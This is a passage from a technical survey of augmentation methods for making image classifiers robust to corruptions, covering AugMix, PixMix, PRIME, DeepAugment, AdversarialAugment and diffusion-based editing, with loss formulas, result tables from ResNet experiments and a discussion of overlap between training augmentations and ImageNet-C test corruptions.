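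$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label y, computed only from the prediction for the original picture. The second is a consistency loss, with weight λ, that penalises differences between the three predictions p, for the original and its two copies.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate it, take the mean M of the three predictions and average their Kullback-Leibler divergences from M:

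$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{orig}}\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|M)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{M_k}$$

The sum runs over the classes k. Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) for each copy. The mean is (0.7, 0.3). For the original,

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx 0.116$$

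and for each copy,

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

The average of 0.116, 0.023 and 0.023 is about 0.054 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the picture does show a dog, the first term of the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) use λ = 12 for ImageNet in *AugMax*. At that value, the consistency term, which penalizes disagreement between the predictions, is about 0.65, roughly six times the first term.

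The Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two predictions. If we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average information that the class gives about which prediction it came from. With three equally likely predictions, this is at most ln 3, about 1.10 nats. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as the limit, which is also correct but much looser for ImageNet, at 6.9 nats. In the two-class example, the limit is ln 2.

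They found that one altered copy worked less well than two and that a third added little. Classifying the extra copies slows training. In Wang and colleagues' measurements with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a pass through the training data took 36% longer with AugMix than with ordinary training.

### Results on corruptions, stability and calibration

The table compares several ways of training ResNet-50, all from the AugMix paper. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the same operations from AutoAugment and the random operations as they did from AugMix. The flip rate is the ImageNet-P score. AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores mean more stable predictions.

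| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
| Random operations | 23.6 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 72.7 | 51.7 |
| Stylized pictures | 27.2 | 73.3 | 55.0 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and stylized pictures | 25.2 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

The text of the paper gives an mCE of 64.1 for the last combination, but the 15 corruption errors in its table average 64.9.

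AugMix lowered the corruption error by 7 points on brightness, the smallest gain, and by 21 points on contrast, the largest. The average fell from 80 to 66 for the three noise corruptions and from 81 to 69 for the other twelve, so the gain was much less concentrated on noise than with Gaussian noise training. Heat maps for CIFAR-10 show that AugMix made a network much less sensitive to stripes of middle and high frequency without the usual increase in sensitivity to low-frequency ones.

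The gains were larger on small images. Averaged over four architectures, error fell from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. Clean error on CIFAR-10 barely changed.

Predictions also became more stable on ImageNet-P. Some of this is expected, because the benchmark includes rotations and sideways shifts, which AugMix uses in training. But the flip rate fell at least as much on perturbations that AugMix does not use, from 66 to 38 on snow and from 62 to 30 on motion blur.

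A third benefit concerns calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues measured the gap as

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\big[(\mathbb{P}(\text{correct}\mid C=c)-c)^2\big]}$$

where C is the confidence. Averaged over the four architectures, standard networks had a gap of 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 23.0% on corrupted ones, so they remained far too confident as their accuracy fell. AugMix reduced these figures to 3.6% and 8.5%. MixUp reached 11.4% on corrupted pictures but worsened calibration on clean ones, to 13.9%.

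### Variety, mixing and the loss

To find out which parts of AugMix matter, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with different combinations of them. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| AutoAugment | 23.9 | 49.6 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
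| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the error fell by a total of 15.7 points. Random operations lowered it by 9.9 points, adding blending by another 3.9, and adding the consistency loss by another 1.9. These contributions depend somewhat on the order in which the components are added, since the consistency loss lowers the error by 2.3 points without blending. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowers the error by 2.8 points without blending and 3.9 with it.

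Random chains also beat AutoAugment by 6 to 7 points here, perhaps because AutoAugment's 25 fixed pairs of operations offer less variety and were chosen only for clean accuracy. On ImageNet, AutoAugment did better, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1 for random operations. Random operations alone accounted for only 4.5 points of AugMix's 12.2-point gain on ImageNet, so blending and the loss seem to matter more on large images.

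The consistency loss, which directly penalises a network for changing its prediction when the picture changes, probably explains most of the improvement in stability. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) trained AugMix without it in *PixMix*, the flip rate on ImageNet-P fell only from 58.0 to 52.7. With the loss, it had fallen to 37.4 in the original experiments. The training differed in other ways too, but random operations without the loss gave a rate of 52.2, close to the 52.7 for AugMix without it.

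### Successors to AugMix

AugMax chooses the blending weights adversarially. PixMix blends in fractals and other intricate pictures. PRIME (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaces the operations themselves with mathematically defined families of distortions. Each cell of the table gives the result for AugMix first and its successor second, with the same network and comparable training. The CIFAR columns give accuracy in percent.

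| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Larger pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax | 89.5 → 90.4 | 62.7 → 65.8 | ImageNet-C: mCE 83.1 → 82.6 |
| PixMix | 87.6 → 90.5 | 64.6 → 69.5 | ImageNet-C: mCE 71.0 → 65.8 |
| PRIME | 88.6 → 89.8 | 64.9 → 68.2 | 100 classes of ImageNet-C: accuracy 60.7% → 71.6% |

The AugMax and PRIME results are for ResNet-18 with the consistency loss. The PixMix results are for a Wide ResNet and ResNet-50, with neither PixMix nor AugMix using the loss. Because of these differences, the table shows each method's gain over AugMix but can't be used to rank AugMax, PRIME and PixMix against one another.

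#### AugMax

AugMix draws its weights blindly, so many of its pictures are easy for the network. Wang and colleagues still draw the operations at random, but then search for the weights that make the picture hardest to classify:

$$(m^*,w^*)=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\;L\big(f_\theta(g(x;m,w)),\,y\big)$$

Here g(x; m, w) is the AugMix image made with weights m and w, and f is the network with its current parameters θ. The method starts from random values of m and w and adjusts them in five small steps on ImageNet, or ten on smaller images, each in the direction that raises the loss. The network then trains on both the original image and the resulting hard mixture, with an added consistency loss.

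Choosing too many of the augmentation settings adversarially lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, a ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 48.5% with standard training and 62.7% with AugMix. When Wang and colleagues chose the strengths of the operations adversarially and the mixing weights at random, accuracy was 56.9%. When they chose both adversarially, it was 38.7%. They argue that a network needs varied training pictures as well as difficult ones, and that adversarial pictures tend to resemble one another.

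AugMax also changes the network's normalisation. Half of the channels use separate statistics for original and adversarial images, as in AdvProp, and the other half use each image's own statistics. This change accounts for part of the gain over AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet scored 89.0% with AugMix, 89.7% with AugMix and the new normalisation, and 90.7% with full AugMax.

On ImageNet, AugMax improved mCE by only half a point and lowered clean accuracy from 68.1% to 67.6%. Each pass took 45% longer than with AugMix, so AugMax offers little there for the extra time.

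#### PixMix

Hendrycks and colleagues designed PixMix to add patterns that the training photographs lack. They collected 14,230 colourful fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are computer-made pictures that strongly activate a particular part of a network. For each training picture, PixMix works as follows:

1. With a probability of one half, apply a random simple operation to the picture.
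2. Choose a number of mixing rounds between 0 and 4.
3. In each round, pick either a newly altered copy of the training picture or a random fractal or feature visualisation.
4. Combine it with the current picture by adding or multiplying the pixel values, with random weights.

In essence, the two ways of combining pictures x and z are

$$a\,x+b\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^{a}\,z^{b}$$

where a and b come from Beta distributions and need not add up to 1. The label stays the same, because a fractal doesn't belong to any of the classes.

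Much of PixMix's gain over AugMix comes from the choice of pictures it mixes in. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 35.4% with AugMix and 30.5% with PixMix, but PixMix's error rose to 34.5% when 300,000 ordinary pictures from the internet replaced its fractals and feature visualisations. Black-and-white fractals alone gave 33.9% and colour fractals 32.3%. Feature visualisations alone gave 30.3%, slightly better than the full mixture, but raised the error on clean images from 20.3% to 21.5%.

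Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the effect to structural complexity. Random noise is unpredictable but has no organisation, whereas a fractal has edges, curves and repeated shapes at many scales. The experiments fit this explanation, but the image sets also differ in colour and contrast, and nobody varied complexity alone.

PixMix also improved calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-C was 12.0% for the standard network, 9.2% with AugMix and 6.3% with PixMix. Clean error on ImageNet was 22.6% with PixMix, about the same as with AugMix.

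#### PRIME

AugMix's operations come from an image-editing library, and there is no particular reason why they should cover the distortions that cameras and weather produce. Modas and colleagues defined three broad families instead:

- A spectral distortion replaces each pixel with a random weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. Depending on the weights, this can blur or sharpen the picture.
- A spatial distortion moves the pixels by a smooth random pattern of displacements that falls to zero at the borders.
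- A colour distortion maps each colour value to a new one by a random curve.

Within each family, they fixed the average strength and the smoothness and otherwise chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the least predictable one. The idea is to avoid favouring any particular distortion. This leads to random coefficients from normal distributions. For a colour value x between 0 and 1, for example, the new value is

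$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),\qquad \beta_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The sine terms are zero at 0 and 1, so black and white don't change. On ImageNet, n can be as high as 500, which makes the curve very wavy. With a single term, n = 100 and β = 0.05, a value of 0.500 stays the same, but 0.505 becomes 0.555. Neighbouring pixels that were almost identical now differ visibly, so the picture looks noisy although the method adds no noise.

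PRIME applies up to three such distortions in each of three chains and blends the results with the original image, much as AugMix does. But PRIME gives the original the same average weight as each chain, a quarter, while AugMix gives it an average weight of half.

On 100 ImageNet classes, PRIME's noise-like colour distortions alone raised accuracy on the noise corruptions from 27.3% to 67.4%. The full method led AugMix by 10.9 points overall, but by an average of 4.7 points on the twelve corruptions other than noise. It was worse than AugMix on fog and on three of the four blurs, and its clean accuracy was lower, at 85.9% compared with 88.7%.

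On all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME had an mCE of 57.5, and one trained with AugMix had 65.3. This comparison isn't strictly matched, because Modas and colleagues took the AugMix network from a public collection and fine-tuned their own without the consistency loss. In the same tests, AugMix improved accuracy over the standard network by 9.1 points on ImageNet-C, 6.5 on ImageNet-C-bar and 4.8 on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

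Blending itself can also imitate corruptions. For instance, averaging a picture with slightly shifted copies of itself blurs it. Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs, then used the features of a separate network to measure the distance between each ImageNet-C corruption of a photograph and the nearest altered version. Blending reduced the average distance from 0.0206 to 0.0175 for AugMix and from 0.0106 to 0.0077 for PRIME. Part of the success of both methods may therefore come from training on pictures that resemble the test images.

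PRIME takes only 27% more training time than standard training. It also works without generating new distortions in every pass. On the 100 ImageNet classes, without the consistency loss, accuracy on corrupted pictures was about 65% with one altered copy of each picture made before training, 67.2% with four copies, and 68.8% with new copies made throughout training.

### Building on these augmentations in 2026

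Researchers still use AugMix and similar methods as a starting point for making small and medium-sized networks more robust. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, leave the augmentation as it is and change the filters in the network's first stage. Their method runs during the first few passes of training:

1. Between passes, compare the filters' responses to clean pictures with their responses to altered versions of the same pictures.
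2. Save the set of filters whose responses change least, with some preference for later passes, when the filters distinguish classes better.
3. After the last of these passes, keep the more stable half of the saved filters and replace the rest with flipped, transposed and reshuffled copies of that half.
4. Continue training as usual.

The method adds less than a second per pass and doesn't slow down the trained network. The table shows results for ResNet-50 without and with the method. The modern recipe combines TrivialAugment, MixUp, CutMix, random erasing and 600 passes of training.

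| Augmentation | mCE | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 76.7 → 72.4 | 75.7 → 74.5 |
| AugMix | 72.8 → 68.1 | 76.2 → 74.9 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 → 67.7 | 76.7 → 75.3 |
| MixUp | 71.7 → 68.1 | 76.7 → 74.9 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 → 61.5 | 80.7 → 79.5 |

The method reduced mCE about as much with AugMix as without it, so the two seem to improve robustness in partly different ways. However, it lowered clean accuracy by more than a point in every row, and with AugMix it slightly worsened the result on ImageNet-C-bar. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and note that they tested only networks of moderate size. They partly avoid it by keeping two networks and sending an image to the refined one only when the first layer's response suggests a corruption. With AugMix, this restored clean accuracy to 76.2%.

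AugMix lowered mCE by only 3.9 points in these experiments, compared with 12.2 in its own paper. Yang and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead of 180 and used the standard PyTorch version of AugMix, which alters the images but omits the consistency loss. AugMix also had a smaller gain without this loss in the PixMix comparison, where it lowered mCE by 7.2 points. The modern recipe lowered mCE by 10.2 points and raised clean accuracy by 5 points, although its designers had not intended it to improve robustness to corruptions.

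## Distortions made by image-to-image networks

An image-to-image network turns one picture into another. The output of a randomly damaged network usually still shows the same object, but with odd colours, textures or blurring. DeepAugment uses these outputs as training pictures. It lowers mCE on ImageNet-C more than AugMix does, and combining the two methods lowers it further. Later methods, which search for the most harmful damage or use a diffusion model, add smaller gains, and the search takes much more computing.

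### How DeepAugment works

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They used two networks that other researchers had already trained, a choice they describe as arbitrary. CAE, a compressive autoencoder, compresses a picture into a compact code and rebuilds it from that code. EDSR, a super-resolution network, produces a sharper, higher-resolution version of a picture.

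The procedure for each network is:

1. Load the trained weights and distort them with a random selection of operations. Some set weights to zero or reverse their signs. Others transpose the filters or convolve them with random ones.
2. Pass a training picture through the damaged network. On the way, distort the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next, for instance by reversing the signs of a random selection.
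3. Save the output with the picture's original label.
4. Go on to the next picture. With a probability of 5%, reload the trained weights first and distort them in a new way.

Each damaged network alters about 20 pictures on average, while the distortions of the activations change with every picture. Running the procedure once with CAE and once with EDSR gives two distorted copies of ImageNet. The classifier trains on both copies and the clean pictures, about 3.8 million pictures in total. Both copies are made before training, so the classifier gets the same distorted pictures in every pass.

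The object usually stays recognizable because convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position. Reversing the sign of a filter may change how every vertical edge in the output looks, but the edges stay where they were. The result also depends on the picture, since the same change to the network affects fur and sky differently.

DeepAugment has no separate check that the object is still visible. It relies on people having chosen suitable operations. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues count 9 of these for CAE and 17 for EDSR in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021). Too much damage can erase a picture. Setting every weight to zero, for example, gives the same blank output for a dog and a car. Small pictures are at greater risk, because a network that blurs away fine detail leaves little of an object 32 pixels wide.

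### Results on ImageNet-C

The table gives results for ResNet-50 from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The last four columns show the average corruption error for each family.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | 81 | 80 | 69 | 77 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepAugment, EDSR only | 23.5 | 64.0 | 56 | 72 | 63 | 64 |
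| DeepAugment, CAE only | 23.2 | 67.0 | 60 | 72 | 62 | 72 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 49 | 68 | 58 | 63 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

About three quarters of DeepAugment's lead over AugMix comes from the three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, the average corruption error is 63 with DeepAugment and 65 with AugMix. Combining the two methods lowers it to 56, so each helps with something the other misses. For example, AugMix is much better on zoom blur, where its error is 64 and DeepAugment's is 76. One likely reason is that AugMix shifts and rotates whole pictures, which most image-to-image networks do poorly, as Calian and colleagues point out.

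The combination also worked on a larger network, lowering the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 from 66.7 to 44.5. Pretraining the same architecture on about a billion labelled Instagram pictures instead gave a higher mCE, 51.7, but a lower clean error, 17.8% compared with 20.1% with the combination.

When the networks are used separately, the choice of network affects which corruptions the classifier handles better. EDSR reduced the error on pixelation from 77 to 46, while CAE reduced it only to 63. On JPEG compression, EDSR reduced the error from 77 to 67, but CAE left it at 78, even though CAE is a compression network. CAE did slightly better on fog. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the error was 58.5% with CAE, 60.3% with EDSR and 57.8% with the two together. Using both networks also gives the classifier more training pictures, and the experiment does not separate that benefit from the benefit of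 two kinds of distortion.

### Noise2Net and untrained networks

CAE and EDSR had to learn to reproduce pictures before anyone could damage them. In a variant called Noise2Net, Hendrycks and colleagues left out this training and used networks with random weights. A picture x passes through four blocks of the form

$$\mathrm{Block}(x)=x+\varepsilon\,f_\Theta(x)$$

where f is a small convolutional network with random weights Θ, and ε sets the strength of the distortion. If ε is zero, the block returns the picture unchanged. Otherwise it adds a randomly filtered version of the picture to the picture itself. The software draws ε between 0.375 and 0.75 and picks new weights for every batch. In each pass through the data, it also changes the size and spacing of the filters.

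Noise2Net distorts pictures during training, using different random filters for each picture in a batch. DeepAugment can't easily do this, because sending a whole batch through one damaged network would distort every picture in the same way.

On ImageNet-R, the error was 57.6% with Noise2Net, 57.8% with CAE and EDSR, and 56.0% with all three. An image-to-image network can therefore be useful for augmentation without having learned anything about images. In Noise2Net, the term x preserves the object in the image, while CAE and EDSR learned to preserve it through training. The comparison is not exact, though, because Noise2Net also had the advantage of new distortions in every pass.

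Hendrycks and colleagues report this comparison only for ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, the best evidence that trained networks are unnecessary comes from PRIME, which also uses random filters. Its mCE of 57.5 with ResNet-50 is lower than DeepAugment's 60.4, although the training recipes differed.

### AdversarialAugment

DeepAugment's operations are specific to CAE and EDSR, and someone has to write new ones for any other network. Calian and colleagues replaced them with a search. Their method, AdversarialAugment, looks for the small change to an image-to-image network's weights that makes its output hardest to classify. The objective has the same min-max form as adversarial training:

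$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu\ \text{ for every layer } i$$

Here c is the image-to-image network with trained weights φ, and δ is the change to those weights. The classifier f has weights θ, and L is its loss on the altered picture with the original label y. The limit ν applies to each layer separately. With ν = 0.015, which worked well on CIFAR-10, the length of the change to a layer's weight vector can be at most 1.5% of the length of that vector.

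For each training picture, the method does the following:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Move every weight of the image-to-image network a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss.
3. If the change to a layer is now too large, scale it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for a total of ten rounds on CIFAR-10 or three on ImageNet.
5. Produce the altered picture and compare it with the original, using a standard measure of structural similarity. If they differ too much, blend the altered picture with the original until the difference is acceptable.
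6. Train the classifier on the result.

The limit on the weights and the blending are both meant to keep the label valid, but neither guarantees it. Two images can be similar overall and still differ in the detail that separates one dog breed from another.

#### When training on distortions is enough

Calian and colleagues also asked when such methods must succeed if they have unlimited training data. They studied simplified versions of DeepAugment and AdversarialAugment with two classes. In both, the classifier's error on corrupted pictures falls to zero under three conditions:

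- The training distortions cover every corruption that can occur in the test.
- No training distortion changes the correct label.
- The network is capable of representing a perfect classifier.

For AdversarialAugment, the search must also find the worst distortion every time, which is not guaranteed in practice.

The first two conditions are hard to satisfy together, because a wider range of distortions is more likely to include some that change the label. Calian and colleagues therefore proved a weaker result for imperfect coverage. Suppose that 2% of pictures are so ambiguous that a distortion could change their label, and that the safe training distortions miss 5% of the corruptions in the test. The error is then at most 2% + 5% = 7%.

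To test whether the first condition is realistic, they searched for weight changes that would make EDSR or CAE imitate each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. Both networks could imitate most of them closely, but not brightness or snow. However, the search only penalised large weight changes and did not impose the limit ν, so some of the imitations may lie outside the range AdversarialAugment uses in training.

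#### Results and cost

The table shows ResNet-50 results without and with AdversarialAugment. For CIFAR-10, the method altered EDSR. For ImageNet, it used four networks: EDSR, CAE, another autoencoder called VQ-VAE, and a U-Net trained to fill in missing pixels.

| Other augmentation | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
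| None | 29.4 → 15.5 | 82.4 → 75.0 | 74.9 → 73.2 | 18.0 → 24.4 |
| AugMix | 12.3 → 9.4 | 77.1 → 72.3 | 74.3 → 71.7 | 19.2 → 24.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 → 12.4 | 73.0 → 65.5 | 72.3 → 70.6 | 21.7 → 27.2 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 → 7.8 | 70.1 → 62.9 | 71.6 → 69.3 | 22.3 → 27.8 |

To reduce computation, Calian and colleagues trained the ImageNet networks on images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels and tested them at the usual 224 by 224. The rows can therefore be compared with each other, but not with DeepAugment's 60.4 or with ImageNet-R results elsewhere.

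On ImageNet-C, the method lowered mCE by 5 to 8 points in every row, so the search finds useful distortions that AugMix and DeepAugment don't supply. It also lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. On CIFAR-10-C, it made almost no difference when DeepAugment was already in use. By itself, the method was less effective than DeepAugment on both benchmarks.

AdversarialAugment's results depended heavily on the choice of network. With CAE alone, it raised ImageNet-C mCE from 82.4 to 86.4 and reduced clean accuracy to 56.7%, but the mixture of four networks that included CAE gave the best results. CAE blurs images and leaves a faint grid on them, so training only on its output probably deprives the classifier of too much fine detail.

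The method also gives some protection against adversarial pixel changes, although it never alters pixels directly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 1/255 rose from 17% to 72%.

The search takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, every training picture needs three forward and backward passes through both the image-to-image network and the classifier before the classifier can train on it, which is about four times the usual work for the classifier alone. DeepAugment needs only one forward pass per distorted picture, done in advance, and AugMix needs no extra network. AdversarialAugment also has to store a different set of changed weights for each picture. To fit these in memory, Calian and colleagues searched for ImageNet distortions one picture at a time on each processor.

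### Conflicting results on small pictures

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, retested DeepAugment along with AugMix, PixMix and two other augmentations. DeepAugment was the best of the five on ImageNet-C, where it lowered the error measure from 69.4 to 56.7, but it raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 31.9%. It also lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 64.4% on PACS and from 68.2% to 44.7% on OfficeHome, two smaller datasets that test networks on a style of picture missing from their training data, such as sketches.

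Yoo and Yoon's explanation is that an augmentation should sometimes produce pictures very close to the original. A network that does well on all these near copies has a low loss throughout a region around each training picture. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the network's loss then also changes little when its weights change slightly, a property known as a flat minimum. They also prove that this gives a tighter bound on the network's error under distribution shift. DeepAugment produced almost no near copies on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet it produced about as many as AugMix.

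Their own results only partly fit this explanation. AugMix and DeepAugment had nearly equal shares of near copies on ImageNet, but AugMix improved the ImageNet-C result by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7, a difference that closeness to the original can't account for.

The CIFAR-10 result also conflicts with that of Calian and colleagues, who found that DeepAugment reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 11.9%. DeepAugment can therefore work on small pictures, and the conflict seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two groups applied it. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, DeepAugment raised the error from 8.1% to 18.0% on a second set of corruptions that the standard network handled well. This suggests that their pictures were distorted severely enough to harm recognition in general. Calian and colleagues trained on both clean and distorted pictures, which may have prevented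 this harm.

### Editing pictures with diffusion models

Diffusion models can alter photographs more realistically than a damaged autoencoder. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, explain that most such augmentation methods now edit real pictures, because pictures generated from scratch often differ too much from the training data. The most common technique, SDEdit, first adds noise to a photograph:

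$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here x₀ is the photograph and ε is Gaussian noise. The factor ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the photograph gradually disappears. SDEdit stops adding noise at a fraction s of the total steps, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Raising s gives more variety but moves the picture further from the original, and at high s the model may replace the object with something else. InstructPix2Pix edits a photograph according to written instructions, such as a request to turn it into a colouring-book page.

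Much of this research aims to improve accuracy when labelled pictures are scarce, which is also what Li and colleagues test. The clearest measurements of robustness to corruptions are for *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023), an earlier and simpler method designed for training classifiers. It adds a random amount of noise to a training picture and then applies the diffusion model only once. The result approximates an average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so it becomes blurrier as the noise increases.

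If a lot of noise is added to an image and then removed, the label can become wrong. Some of the dogs that Sastry and colleagues altered this way look like buildings, but they found that this did little harm. The images with doubtful labels are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about them. Sastry and colleagues avoided removing the noise in many steps because that could produce a sharp, convincing picture of the wrong object, with no sign that its label is unreliable.

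The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy in percent without and with DiffAug training. The ImageNet-C figures are for the highest severity only. In the third column, the classifier's prediction is averaged over the test picture and nine versions altered by DiffAug.

| Other augmentation | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C with averaging | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 → 20.9 | 27.1 → 32.2 | 76.2 → 76.0 |
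| AugMix | 26.7 → 29.5 | 34.1 → 38.6 | 77.5 → 77.3 |
| DeepAugment | 31.9 → 33.8 | 37.1 → 40.4 | 76.7 → 76.5 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 39.5 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 44.8 | 75.8 → 75.7 |

Training with DiffAug added 2 to 3 points in every row and barely reduced clean accuracy, but DeepAugment alone added 14 points. Some of the gain in the last three rows may come from extra training, because Sastry and colleagues fine-tuned published networks for ten more passes. On ImageNet-R, DiffAug training helped only slightly. The diffusion model was more useful at test time, where averaging raised the standard network's accuracy by 9 points without retraining. However, averaging requires ten predictions per picture, and it reduced that network's clean accuracy to 71.4%. With DiffAug training, clean accuracy under averaging was 75.1%.

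Sastry and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. Many other methods use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so a gain in robustness may come from those pictures rather than from the editing. The same uncertainty applies to the stylized synthetic pictures of Siedel and colleagues.

Keeping the labels correct is also difficult. *InstructMixup* (2026) warns that diffusion-based augmentation takes a lot of computing and can produce unfaithful pictures, especially when the generator was not trained on similar data. One remedy is to filter the output automatically. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) did this for a benchmark of generated pictures with gradually increasing snow and other changes of weather or style. Its filter combines four checks, two comparing the picture with a written description and two comparing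 it with the unshifted version, and rejects a picture that fails at least two. It caught 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on descriptions alone caught 90% but wrongly rejected 36%, and many of those were merely hard to recognise, so using such a filter in training would discard some of the most useful examples.

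## Overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions

Several of the main augmentation methods train on distortions that match or resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, though none trains on its images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, treat corruption robustness as a second learning task on top of ordinary classification, with the augmentations as the training set and the corruptions as the test set. Both sets are small, with 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C and only about ten basic operations in several augmentation methods. An augmentation that reproduces a test corruption therefore amounts to training on the test set, even if the photographs are new, and a good score no longer shows how the network would handle unanticipated corruptions.

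Training with Gaussian noise overlaps exactly with the Gaussian noise corruption used at test time. AugMix and PRIME overlap partly with the test corruptions, because their operations can imitate corruptions that their designers deliberately left out.

### The training rule for ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure how well networks cope with new corruptions, as people do with an unfamiliar Instagram filter. They allow researchers to train on ImageNet and any other dataset. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because it would make networks look more robust than they are, and they ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. Other distortions, such as uniform noise, are acceptable, as are the usual cropping and mirroring. They supply four additional corruptions, such as speckle noise, for tuning.

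The rule doesn't specify how different a training distortion has to be from the test corruptions. Information about the test can get into a method in at least four ways:

- The training includes a test corruption. AutoAugment's original operations, for example, include changes of contrast.
- The training includes a close relative of a test corruption, such as speckle noise instead of Gaussian noise.
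- A different operation happens to produce similar pictures. Shifting a picture is not blurring it, but several shifted copies laid over one another look blurred.
- Researchers choose a method or its settings by the ImageNet-C score.

### What the main methods left out

For each method, the table lists what its designers or later users left out, what remained that could help on ImageNet-C, and the resulting kind of overlap.

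| Method | Left out | What remained | Kind of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise training | Nothing | Gaussian noise | Same corruption, with the noise strength chosen by benchmark score |
| Adversarial noise training | Nothing | Learned noise, which starts out Gaussian | Close relative |
| Patch Gaussian | Nothing | Gaussian noise in squares | Same corruption |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Nothing | Textures and colours of paintings | None obvious |
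| AutoAugment, as tested for AugMix | Contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, Cutout | Autocontrast, equalize, posterize, solarize, shifts | Look-alike operations |
| AugMix | The same five, and any noise or blur | The same, blended | Look-alike operations |
| PRIME | Added noise | Random filters, displacements and colour curves | Look-alike operations |
| DeepAugment | ImageNet-C's corruptions, according to its designers | Random filtering and sign changes inside a network | Probably look-alike operations |

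Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets when the training included a test corruption. They also bracketed adversarial noise training that treats each pixel separately, but not the version that links neighbouring pixels, because they considered its noise different enough from the test noise. Their results make this distinction doubtful, since the two versions improve accuracy on the test noise by nearly the same amount. Judging from the averages with and without the noise corruptions, accuracy on noise was about 65% for the bracketed version and 64% for the unbracketed one, compared with 27% for a standard network.

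Training on a similar corruption instead of the tested one doesn't remove the advantage either. Gaussian noise is in the test, so for their comparison with AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues used a version of Patch Gaussian that fills the squares with uniform noise. This follows the rule, but the corruption error still fell by 12 points on the three noise corruptions, compared with 5 on the other twelve.

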